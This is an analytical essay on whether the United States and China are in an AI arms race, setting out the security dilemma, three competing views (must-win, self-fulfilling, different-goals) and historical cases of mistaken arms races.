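# Mistaken Beliefs About an AI Arms Race Between States

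## What an AI arms race is, and how a state can be wrong about being in one

In an arms race, two or more rivals quickly build up a military or strategic capability in response to one another. For nearly a decade, American politicians and officials have used the term, or a similar one, for the contest between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. A government may wrongly believe that its rival is racing, or that a racing rival is harmless. It may also misjudge who is ahead, or what a winner could and would do.

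Governments are already acting on their beliefs about whether they are in a race. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, who ordered AI into a range of military systems, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how well the goals an AI system pursues match the goals people want it to pursue.) Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." A good deal of risk is worth taking if China is racing and the winner could dominate the loser. Otherwise, the United States is taking that risk for little benefit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers in racing: the rival may win anyway, the race may start a war, and people may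 lose control of the AI.

### Arms races and ordinary competition

Most competition over technology among states and companies is not an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre applies a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace set out in 1979. For an arms race, Wallace required the military spending of two or more states to grow abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. The states also had to have comparable strength and closely entangled foreign policies. By Wallace's figures, military budgets normally grew by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grew by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%.

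The United States and China arguably meet the criteria for strength and entanglement, but in Scharre's view they don't meet the one for spending. Bloomberg Government estimated American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. That amount could double without bringing total spending near Wallace's range. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition" over which military can learn to use the technology.

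The two kinds of competition also differ in motive. Leading AI companies seek profit, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of their success. A company that cuts its prices because a foreign competitor did so is not arming. But a country can still lose a great deal in a competition that isn't an arms race. Scharre compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and notes that between 1830 and 1890 output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by 7% in Russia, and a gap in military power followed.

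Wallace's test misses most investment in AI, which comes from private firms whose data centres appear in no defence budget. That investment would still have strategic weight if what those firms build could overturn the balance of power, so the definition above includes the words "or strategic".

### What the race would be for

Most talk of a decisive race concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such tasks. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow quickly from AGI, because AI that can do AI research would help to build its successor, which would do the research better still. Rendall and colleagues see an early form of this loop in the coding agents that AI companies already use.

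A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others, including those with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to such a lead, but some analysts think a superintelligence could overcome them by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues contrast this view with that of the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat such schemes, and of others who expect spies to erase any lead.

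### Four beliefs in one phrase

An official who says "we are in a race" may be asserting up to four things:

1. The rival is racing towards the same goal.
2. We are ahead, or behind, by a certain margin.
3. Whoever arrives first gains a decisive advantage.
4. The rival would use that advantage against us.

A government holds a race belief when it thinks a rival is racing it to a decisive AI capability. Its position is how far ahead of or behind the rival it is. It overestimates its position when it thinks it is further ahead, or less far behind, than it is.

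In a hypothetical case, the government of Norland believes that another country, Sudria, is racing to build AGI, that Sudria is a year behind, that the first country to build AGI will be able to dictate terms, and that Sudria would do so if it were first. Any one of these beliefs can be false even if the others are true.

Norland could be wrong in four ways. First, Sudria may have no AGI programme and be spending its money on factory robots instead. Norland is then racing nobody, even if it is right that Sudria is a year behind, that AGI would be decisive, and that Sudria would use it to bully Norland. Second, Sudria may be racing for the prize and purpose that Norland fears, but be one month behind instead of twelve. Norland then spends half a year on safety tests it thinks it has time for, and loses the race. Third, Norland may be right about Sudria's programme, timing and malice, but wrong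 that AGI would be decisive. If each state's submarines stay hidden from the other whatever either builds, the winner gets a better economy but no power to command the other. Fourth, Sudria may be racing, a year behind and able to dictate terms if it won, but want AGI only because it fears Norland, and it would leave Norland alone.

Each case calls for a different policy. Better intelligence on laboratories would help with the first two but not the last. In practice, though, the beliefs tend to occur together. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) observed in *War and Misperception* that leaders' estimates of their military and diplomatic chances are logically independent but may be linked in the mind. Leaders who see no hope of a settlement may convince themselves that they can win.

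### The security dilemma

Two countries can end up racing even if neither wants to dominate the other, because many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) calls this the security dilemma.

No world government enforces promises between states, so a state that is unsure of another builds a new capability for its own protection. The other state can see the capability but not the motive. Even if it trusts the current leaders, it has to allow for their successors, so it builds too. The first state knows it meant no harm, so it interprets the response as hostile and builds more. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade.

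Jervis modelled the choice on Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, which each of them likes best. A hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets a smaller meal and ruins the hunt for the others. For states the best outcome is that both hold back, then sprinting alone, then both sprinting, and the worst is to hold back while the other sprints. (A sprint is a crash national programme to reach a capability before a rival does.)

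In a made-up example, the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a state, from best to worst. The state does better to hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is sprinting is below 50%. Suppose the state then comes to believe that a rival with AGI could dictate terms to it, which lowers the worst score from 1 to −17 and leaves the others unchanged. The threshold drops to 5%, so a state that believes in decisive advantage needs very little evidence that its rival is sprinting before it sprints too.

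Jervis thought the fear of suffering for holding back drove the dilemma more than anything else. He cited the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

He also found a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three outcomes (Britain builds, Russia builds, both build) and recommended building, but never listed the possibility that neither would. Arbel and Tokson think talk of an AI race similarly hides options such as shared safety standards. They add that such talk can create the dilemma it describes, since each country's extra investment looks like aggressive intent to the other. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China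 is racing now, but think it may feel compelled to start if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted.

Threats between states can escalate without any misunderstanding. The United States and Japan traded escalating threats through the 1930s, and on Jervis's reading the exchange mostly revealed an existing conflict, because Japan would not give up dominance of China and the United States would not accept it.

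### Why governments misread each other

Evidence about a rival's intentions almost always allows more than one reading. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argued that decision-makers fit new information to what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident. He drew partly on a laboratory experiment in which people were slower to recognise playing cards whose suit colours were reversed, and at first often mistook them for normal cards. He did not think that fitting information to existing beliefs was irrational, because nobody can revise a theory to fit every fact. Churchill was right about Hitler, but he fitted each Nazi move to his existing view much as Chamberlain did.

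A state's strength in AI is harder to measure than its missile stockpile, which can at least be counted. CEPA argues that there are so many competing statistics on AI, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that a careful selection can support any story about who is ahead.

Jervis also hypothesised that governments tend to see other states as more hostile, and as more centralised and coordinated, than they are. An observer who overestimates coordination will read the separate plans of foreign companies, ministries and provinces as one national programme. Twenty years later, Jervis still thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. This was a historian's impression rather than a count, and he warned that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relations. He also named exceptions. Britain in the 1930s attributed German hostility largely to fear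 of encirclement, and Israel before the 1973 war thought that Egypt feared attack.

A bias towards suspicion does not always need correcting, either. A leader should weigh how likely each error is and how much harm it would do, and wrongly trusting an aggressor may do far more harm than an unnecessary build-up. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, once argued for arming in case of doubt, because if the Soviet Union turned out to be peaceful, the only loss would be money. Jervis quoted him as an example of someone who forgets that the build-up may frighten the other side. In a race to AGI, needless suspicion could also lead to skipped safety tests, so the two errors are harder to weigh than Perle supposed.

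### False alarms, missed rivals and suboptimal arming

A false alarm occurs when a state races against a rival that is not racing, and a missed rival occurs when it fails to respond to one that is. These errors correspond to two accounts of how wars start that Jervis compared. In one, modelled loosely on 1914, states exaggerate each other's hostility and frighten each other into war. In the other, modelled on the 1930s, an aggressor underestimates the resolve of states that have done too little to show it. Jervis thought that people who argue over these accounts disagree mainly about what the particular rival wants.

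A state can be right about its rival and still respond badly. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Charles Glaser (2004) judged a build-up by whether it was the state's best way to protect itself. When the security environment requires arms, arming is the best choice available, even if it risks war. A build-up that is poorly matched to the environment leaves the state less safe, and Glaser calls this suboptimal arming.

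False alarms and suboptimal arming overlap but are not the same. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, which applied Glaser's idea to AI, acknowledges that some mistaken sprints do no great harm. A state with poor intelligence and a dangerous enemy may have been right to sprint even if it later learns that the enemy was not racing. The belief in a missile gap in the late 1950s, a Soviet lead that did not exist, is harder to excuse. A state may also face a rival that really is racing and choose a sprint that helps that rival. Arbel and Tokson point to o1, the model OpenAI used in September 2024 to show that letting an AI reason at length before answering worked at scale. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew which approach to pursue, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

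A government cannot be sure which error it is making, so Jervis advised policies that would not fail disastrously if their assumptions proved wrong. They should deter an aggressor but also reassure a frightened neighbour enough not to provoke it. He admitted that neither officials nor academics had worked out how to design such policies.

### The race claim in Washington

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Vladimir Putin said the same year that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", a view Scharre described as commonplace in the world's capitals in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019). By then the White House had launched an American AI Initiative and the Pentagon an AI strategy, though Michael Griffin, an under secretary of defense, had said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but "we're not yet in it". In late 2019 the presidential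 candidate Andrew Yang said in a television debate that the United States was potentially losing one. He cited China's store of data and its research spending, according to Pascal and Hwang's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019).

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made AGI the stated goal of the race. The Commission advises Congress and cannot start programmes itself. Its top recommendation, as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as a system that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. They also judged the two countries "neck and neck", as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program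 to outpace China*. But that sentence covers critical and emerging technologies in general, where the leader varies by technology, and does not compare the two countries on AGI specifically.

DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, and within days Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a loop in such episodes, where officials use claims of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race.

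On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race" (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). The White House's *AI Action Plan* page says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and that the winner will have the power to set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. Those would be large gains, but they fall well short of the power to dictate terms to a nuclear-armed state. By September 2026, the president had shortened the claim to "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

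The same administration has let Nvidia ship its highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently raced either. An analyst in Beijing who relied on the speeches would conclude that the United States was racing, but might doubt it after looking at the export licences.

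## Three views of the AI race between the United States and China

Western analysts disagree about whether the United States and China are in an AI race. Some think the two countries are heading into a race for superintelligence that the United States has to win (the must-win view). Others think that no such race has begun, but that American talk of one could start it (the self-fulfilling view). A third group thinks the competition is real, but that the two countries mostly want different things from AI (the different-goals view). Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as what Chinese officials want, but critics also attack the reasoning behind each view.

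### The must-win view

The best-known case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), one chapter of an essay series called *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner had worked as a researcher at OpenAI. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence would give the state that has it a decisive advantage over states that don't, and a lead of a year or two, perhaps only months, would be enough.
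2. China is behind but could catch up by building faster and by stealing what it lacks, and sooner or later it will try.
3. A dictatorship with a decisive advantage could dominate other countries and make its own rule permanent.
4. Superintelligence is dangerous to build, and only a state with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down and build it safely.
5. A treaty to hold both sides back would probably fail, because a short dash by either could win everything.
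6. So the United States and its allies must get well ahead and stay there.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If billions of automated researchers squeezed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the hardest case, a rival that has them. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces too, but other analysts dispute this.

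Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party), and did not claim that China was already racing in 2024. He expected the early automation of software engineering, and the money it earned, to alert the CCP. China would then have two ways to catch up. One was to build data centres and the power plants to run them. The largest future data centres might need 100 gigawatts of power, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Chinese chips were worse, but Aschenbrenner thought China could manage with them. Manufacturing the processor made up less than 5% of the cost of an Nvidia chip, and chips made up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre. On those figures, tripling the manufacturing cost would add only about 6% to the cost of a data centre.

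The other way is theft. Aschenbrenner thought the methods of American laboratories might soon be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that the laboratories' security was so poor that China could steal them. He wrote that much of what matters would fit into an hour-long phone call. Spies could also copy a finished model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. China would then not need to train its own model.

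Evidence that China is not racing today therefore does not refute him. He fears that the United States will overlook China as a rival and be unprepared when it starts late and catches up quickly.

He says he doesn't know the Party's intentions, and allows that it might behave responsibly even if China won the race and had superintelligence. But he thinks the risk is too large to take, and points to the camps in Xinjiang, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan. A dictator with a robotic army and police force built to obey him alone would not have to worry about coups and revolts, as past dictators did.

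The most original part of Aschenbrenner's argument is a safety reason for wanting a lead, addressed to people who worry about AI accidents and usually oppose racing. Suppose developers are halfway to superintelligence when they find that they cannot tell whether their AI is obeying them and need six months to find out. With a two-year lead, they can stop for six months and still be eighteen months ahead. If their lead is only two months, the rival will pass them in the third month of a pause, so they will probably continue and hope the AI is obeying them. Aschenbrenner calls the pause a way to "cash in" part of the lead, but it works only if the developers know how long their lead is.

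Aschenbrenner argues against agreeing with China that both will go slowly, using a comparison with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so a side that secretly built a few more would have gained almost nothing. Had both gone down to zero, a side that secretly built a few dozen would have had the other at its mercy. He thinks an agreement on superintelligence would resemble the agreement at zero, since a few months of secret work could be decisive. He would instead have the United States negotiate from strength. Once everyone could see that the United States would win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the technology's peaceful benefits, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

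Company leaders have made similar arguments. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum report in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both argue that the future of democracy depends on democracies building AGI first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes Amodei's 2024 plan, in which allied countries would build AI quickly and deny rivals the chips to do the same. Authoritarian states could then either become liberal democracies and share in the wealth or face a far stronger military.

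The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a more cautious case for preparing in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The paper assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what the two governments should do. It rejects much of Aschenbrenner's picture. It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. It also denies that AGI would bring dominance by itself, because a state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and might sometimes fail to find them.

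Yet some of its advice would suit a race. CNAS wants the United States to keep its technology out of Chinese AI development, and to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI. It also wants the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal Chinese AGI if China gets there first. That last recommendation makes sense only if there would still be time to copy Chinese AGI, so CNAS cannot think that building AGI first would settle the race immediately. The exercise is also risky, because a Chinese official who heard of it would find it hard to know whether the United States was only studying intervention or planning it. CNAS also recommends talks with China that include AGI.

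Critics of the must-win view ask what the United States would do after winning. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what good it would do the United States to reach AGI a year or two early if it then stood by while China caught up. Arbel and Tokson see only a few ways to make the lead last. The United States could conquer China, destroy its capacity for AI research and watch it indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation until it submits. They argue that American officials should tell the public if this is what they mean by winning.

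Aschenbrenner's answer is that the two countries would make a deal. He thinks China would accept because it would have no better option, and the United States would offer because it would rather avoid a desperate attack. But China would have to trust a promise that the United States could break without penalty. A Chinese leader who had read both Aschenbrenner and Amodei could not be sure what the promise was, since Aschenbrenner offers to leave China's government alone and Amodei wants it replaced. China would also know in advance that one side was about to pull away for good, and Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first before that happens. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might help states make commitments they cannot later break, but nobody has shown how. Without something of the kind, the must-win view gives good reasons for wanting a lead but doesn't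 explain well how the contest would end peacefully.

### The self-fulfilling view

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, has worried about race talk for years. With Stephen Cave he examined the dangers of the talk as well as those of an actual race in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018). The two had in mind developers who cut corners on safety and governments that drift towards conflict. His later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, appears in Rangeley and Fairfax's *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, reach a similar conclusion by another route. Put together, the case looks like this:

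1. A race takes at least two competitors, and China is not trying to reach AGI first.
2. AI development has no finish line, so neither country can win for good.
3. What the leader discovers soon reaches the follower, so a leader who speeds up pulls the follower along.
4. A government that believes it is in a race takes less care over safety and gives its rival reasons to start racing.
5. So the United States should drop the idea of a race, regulate AI as it regulates other technologies, and look for agreements with China.

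In a 2025 article in The Wire China, written with the researcher Kristy Loke, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, and that its leaders had not made it a national goal. On this account, the race to AGI that does exist is between American companies. According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. If later evidence showed that China had started racing, this part of the case would fail, but Arbel and Tokson's points about finish lines and leaks would still hold because they apply to any two countries with capable engineers.

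#### Is there a finish line?

The White House compares the AI race with the space race, which the United States won by landing people on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson reply that AI has no equivalent moment, because each new model gives its owner an advantage only until somebody copies it. Advantages in weapons have usually been temporary too. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also cites the bomb, and argues that Chinese laboratories would probably be close behind if the United States built a superintelligence. Its author doubts that AI will give either country a decisive advantage, but is not sceptical about AI itself, and prefers to talk of winning "the AI future" than of winning a race.

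The commercial prize may also be temporary. A social network gains value as more people join it, which makes it hard for rivals to compete. Arbel and Tokson see little of this effect in AI products, whose users switch when a rival is cheaper or more convenient. They acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether any company will find a way to keep its customers.

The strongest candidate for a finish line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Arbel and Tokson treat it as a possible exception to their argument but give reasons to doubt it. Technologies usually meet diminishing returns, and AI systems have needed ever larger increases in computing power for each step in performance. Chips and electricity would also run short, and China has the advantage in electricity. They argue that unless self-improvement brings exponential gains, a follower would soon catch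 up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

Arbel and Tokson give good reasons to expect that a lead would end, but Aschenbrenner's argument requires only that the lead be very large while it lasts and that the leader use it in time. How large it gets depends on how fast the AIs improve. Suppose Norland's AI starts improving itself twelve months before Sudria's, and each then doubles in capability every month. Norland's AI is 4,096 times as capable as Sudria's for as long as both keep doubling. If they eventually hit the same limit, Sudria reaches it a year after Norland and the gap closes. If each doubles only once a year instead, the same twelve-month lead never makes Norland's AI more than twice as capable.

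*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the widely read science and forecasting blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the same example to argue against him. It argues that AI has a single critical point only if self-improvement is extremely fast, and that the winner would then almost certainly lose control, because nobody can correct the faults of an AI that becomes vastly more capable overnight. If progress is slower, people can correct the faults, but coming first matters much less. The must-win view requires a leap fast enough for a year's lead to be decisive but slow enough for the leader to pause and run tests. Aschenbrenner imagines such a leap, with a six-month delay in the middle. That is possible, but it is a narrower claim than "whoever is first wins".

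Superintelligence also poses some difficulty for Arbel and Tokson's position. They accept that its strategic advantages could be enormous, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the leader would gain little. They then switch to a different argument, that racing to build such a system is a race "toward a brick wall" because nobody yet knows how to make it reliably share human goals. That is a good reason not to race, but it concerns the danger of winning, and a government that thought it could solve the safety problem would still see an advantage worth winning.

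#### Does knowledge leak?

Arbel and Tokson collect cases to show that a leader's advances often make progress easier for everyone behind it. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. American and Chinese companies have also learned from each other. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, a model that Meta had released openly, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to study DeepSeek's success. Companies also train models on the answers of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has documented what it calls industrial-scale distillation by DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

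They name two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuits on chips. They argue that both leads depend on factories, vast amounts of capital and manufacturing skills that nobody can learn from a paper. AI methods spread more easily, through publications, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. But the most advanced AI also needs the most advanced chips. A lead in AI would therefore have some of the durability of a lead in lithography if progress depends mainly on computing power, while followers could catch up sooner if progress depends mainly on new methods. Arbel and Tokson think that OpenAI's o1 shifted the competition from computing power towards methods, where Chinese laboratories could compete as equals.

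Aschenbrenner agrees with Arbel and Tokson that American laboratories leak, but he wants to lock the laboratories down, whereas they want the country to stop paying for discoveries that it will end up sharing. His plan would help against spies. It would do less in a case like o1, where the most useful fact was evident from the product itself. To keep that kind of secret, a laboratory would also have to hide its best models from its customers.

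#### Can the belief make itself true?

Suppose the US government believes that China is racing to build AGI, when China mainly wants better factories. The United States restricts chip sales, invests heavily in its own laboratories and announces that it intends to dominate. A few Chinese officials already wanted an AGI programme but were ignored by their colleagues, and they can now cite the American actions to support their case. China starts a programme, American intelligence discovers it, and the original warnings of a race seem to have been correct.

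Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", one that comes true through the actions it inspires. The process resembles the security dilemma, except that it starts from a mistake and then removes the evidence of it, so historians could later take a false alarm for a well-founded warning. Transformer reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" for this reason. Contributors to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge, also think the idea is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the charge against Aschenbrenner himself, arguing that his essay helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe.

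One remark offers a little direct evidence of how this might work. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, according to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This suggests that the process could happen without Chinese leaders panicking, if people who favor caution lose arguments to more ambitious colleagues.

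This argument has a timing problem. American politicians have talked of an AI race for nearly ten years, and in October 2022 the United States imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips. If China is still not racing to AGI despite this, such talk cannot be very effective at starting a race. If China has begun racing, the race is real no matter who started it, and a government that refuses to believe in it may overlook a rival.

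Defenders of the view can answer that most of those years don't count. The early talk was about leadership in AI generally, and official calls to race for AGI are much more recent, so Beijing may only now be responding. They can add that a race that began by mistake should be easier to stop than one between states with a real conflict, because neither side wanted it. Both points are reasonable, but they make the view hard to test. CNAS's finding that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities fits the view that American talk is having an effect, but it would also fit if Chinese officials had only watched the technology improve. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know what those officials said to each other when they changed their minds.

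Aschenbrenner expects the technology alone to convince the Chinese government that AI matters, in which case American restraint would achieve little. Restraint could still affect what sort of programme China starts. A government that sees money in AI will build data centres and train engineers, while one that thinks a rival is about to dictate terms to it has a reason to rush and skip the safety tests.

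### The different-goals view

Colin Kahl, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks the competition is real but that Washington misdescribes it. His *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) and a shorter piece by Kulacki (2025), *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, supply most of the following argument:

1. Countries compete over AI in several areas: the most advanced models, the chips and data centres behind them, the technology and standards that the rest of the world adopts, and AI in physical things such as robots, factories, vehicles and weapons.
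2. The United States and China are concentrating on different areas.
3. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in another.
4. So the likeliest result is two AI powers with different strengths, and the United States should prepare for a long competition while working with China on the risks they share.

Kahl calls this result an asymmetric bipolarity. By his figures, American companies controlled roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2026, and Chinese companies controlled about 10%. American companies also had the best models. But for everyday work such as translation, summaries and routine code, he judged the difference between the best American and Chinese models to be already marginal. A factory owner in Brazil who wants software to check for faulty parts may therefore choose a Chinese model that is slightly worse but much cheaper.

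The Trump administration allowed Nvidia's H200 sales on the theory that China would then depend on American technology while the United States kept its edge. Kahl worries that the sales could help Chinese companies spread their models abroad and put AI into machines and infrastructure. In his view, the United States could lose ground in these areas even if its companies stayed ahead at the frontier, the contest it watches most closely.

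Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes the same split from the Chinese side. He cites an AI expert from a leading Chinese university who, at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025, described hundreds of small and medium-sized companies competing to sell AI with immediate uses. Many of them work on "embodied" AI, which is AI in robots and other machines. The expert acknowledged that the big Chinese companies also pursue AGI, but said that it does not drive Party policy or local government investment. Kulacki adds that Party leaders regard AI as one tool among many for governing the country. His account of Chinese priorities relies heavily on this one unnamed speaker, who may have wanted to reassure a foreign audience, so it is more useful as a statement of the view than as proof of it.

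Kahl and Kulacki would give a president different advice. Kahl sees control of computing power as America's main advantage and worries about selling it. Kulacki thinks decades of American restrictions have failed to slow Chinese technology, and notes that some analysts believe they sped it up by forcing China to rely on itself. Their diagnosis is close to that of Graylin, who in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* accepts that the competition and its risks are real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a permanent advantage.

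Unlike the self-fulfilling view, they all hold that there is something to lose. A government that watched only the race to AGI could rush towards a goal that Beijing was not pursuing and fail to notice Chinese companies taking the world market for factory robots.

One objection is that AGI would also speed up progress in other areas, because it could design robots, plan factories and make models cheaper to run. Aschenbrenner expects automated labour to raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, so that within a decade the leading countries' economies would be far larger than the rest. If he is right, a country that chose robots over AGI has made a mistake, and its leaders would change course once they noticed. They could do so fairly quickly, since many of the engineers and data centres that serve factories could also work on larger models. The two countries' goals would then differ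 only until AGI looked close.

The best reply to the different-goals view comes from CNAS's point about turning AGI into power. Even with a design for a better robot, someone still has to build the plant, find the metals and train the people who maintain the machines, and a country that already has the factories can do this sooner. China might therefore reach AGI a year after the United States and still get more out of it in the first five years. Its investment in industry would then be a preparation for AGI as much as an alternative to it, whether or not anyone in Beijing intended that.

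The reply is weaker for capabilities that need little industry. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might shut down a rival's armed forces within months by hacking alone, and having more robot factories would not help against that. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of AGI's power would come through software rather than through things that people or machines have to build.

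### Where the views part

A person can hold parts of all three views. CNAS comes close, since it has doubts about Chinese ambitions and lists ways that AGI might fail to bring power, but still advises preparing to steal AGI. Someone could also accept Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of what China wants today and Aschenbrenner's account of what it will want in a few years. That person would still have to decide whether to use the years in between to pull ahead, as Aschenbrenner would, or to talk to Beijing, as Ó hÉigeartaigh would.

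| Question | Must-win view | Self-fulfilling view | Different-goals view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does China want? | To catch up in AGI, once its leaders see the stakes | Growth through useful AI, unless American behaviour pushes it towards AGI | AI in factories, machines and foreign markets; AGI is a side interest |
| Who is ahead? | The United States, but China could build and steal its way level | The United States, but leaks keep any lead short | The United States in models and computing power; China in parts of industry |
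| What does a lead buy? | A decisive advantage, and time for safety | Modest gains that soon fade | Strength in one area, which may not carry over |
| What does home politics do? | Complacency and slow permits waste the American lead | Companies and politicians who profit from race talk spread it | Fixation on one contest hides the others |
| What would China do with AGI? | Perhaps dominate other countries and make Party rule permanent | Gain no lasting dominance, since others would catch up | Use it as one more tool for growth and government |

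## Past arms races that rested on mistaken beliefs

On the self-fulfilling view, a government can start a race by sprinting against a rival that isn't racing. Haydn Belfield argues in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that the United States has sprinted by mistake twice, against Germany in the 1940s and the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. He says that both times, brilliant and well-meaning experts believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy, urged their government to sprint, and sped up the development of a dangerous weapon. He fears that AI researchers will do the same with AGI.

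Belfield relied mainly on two books, Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation. Declassified records and later historians support the core of Belfield's story about missiles, but they correct some details and make its lesson less simple.

### The German atomic bomb

German scientists were the first to split the nucleus of a heavy element, and physicists who had fled Hitler saw no reason why Germany would lose its lead. They knew little about what German laboratories were doing. In August 1939 Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American nuclear programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and in its most expensive year the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP.

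According to Belfield, Germany decided in June 1942 not to start a crash programme to build a bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms factories needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist, also couldn't rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. From then on the United States had no German rival to beat. The fear of a German bomb had still been reasonable when Roosevelt approved the American programme eight months earlier, because Germany had not yet decided.

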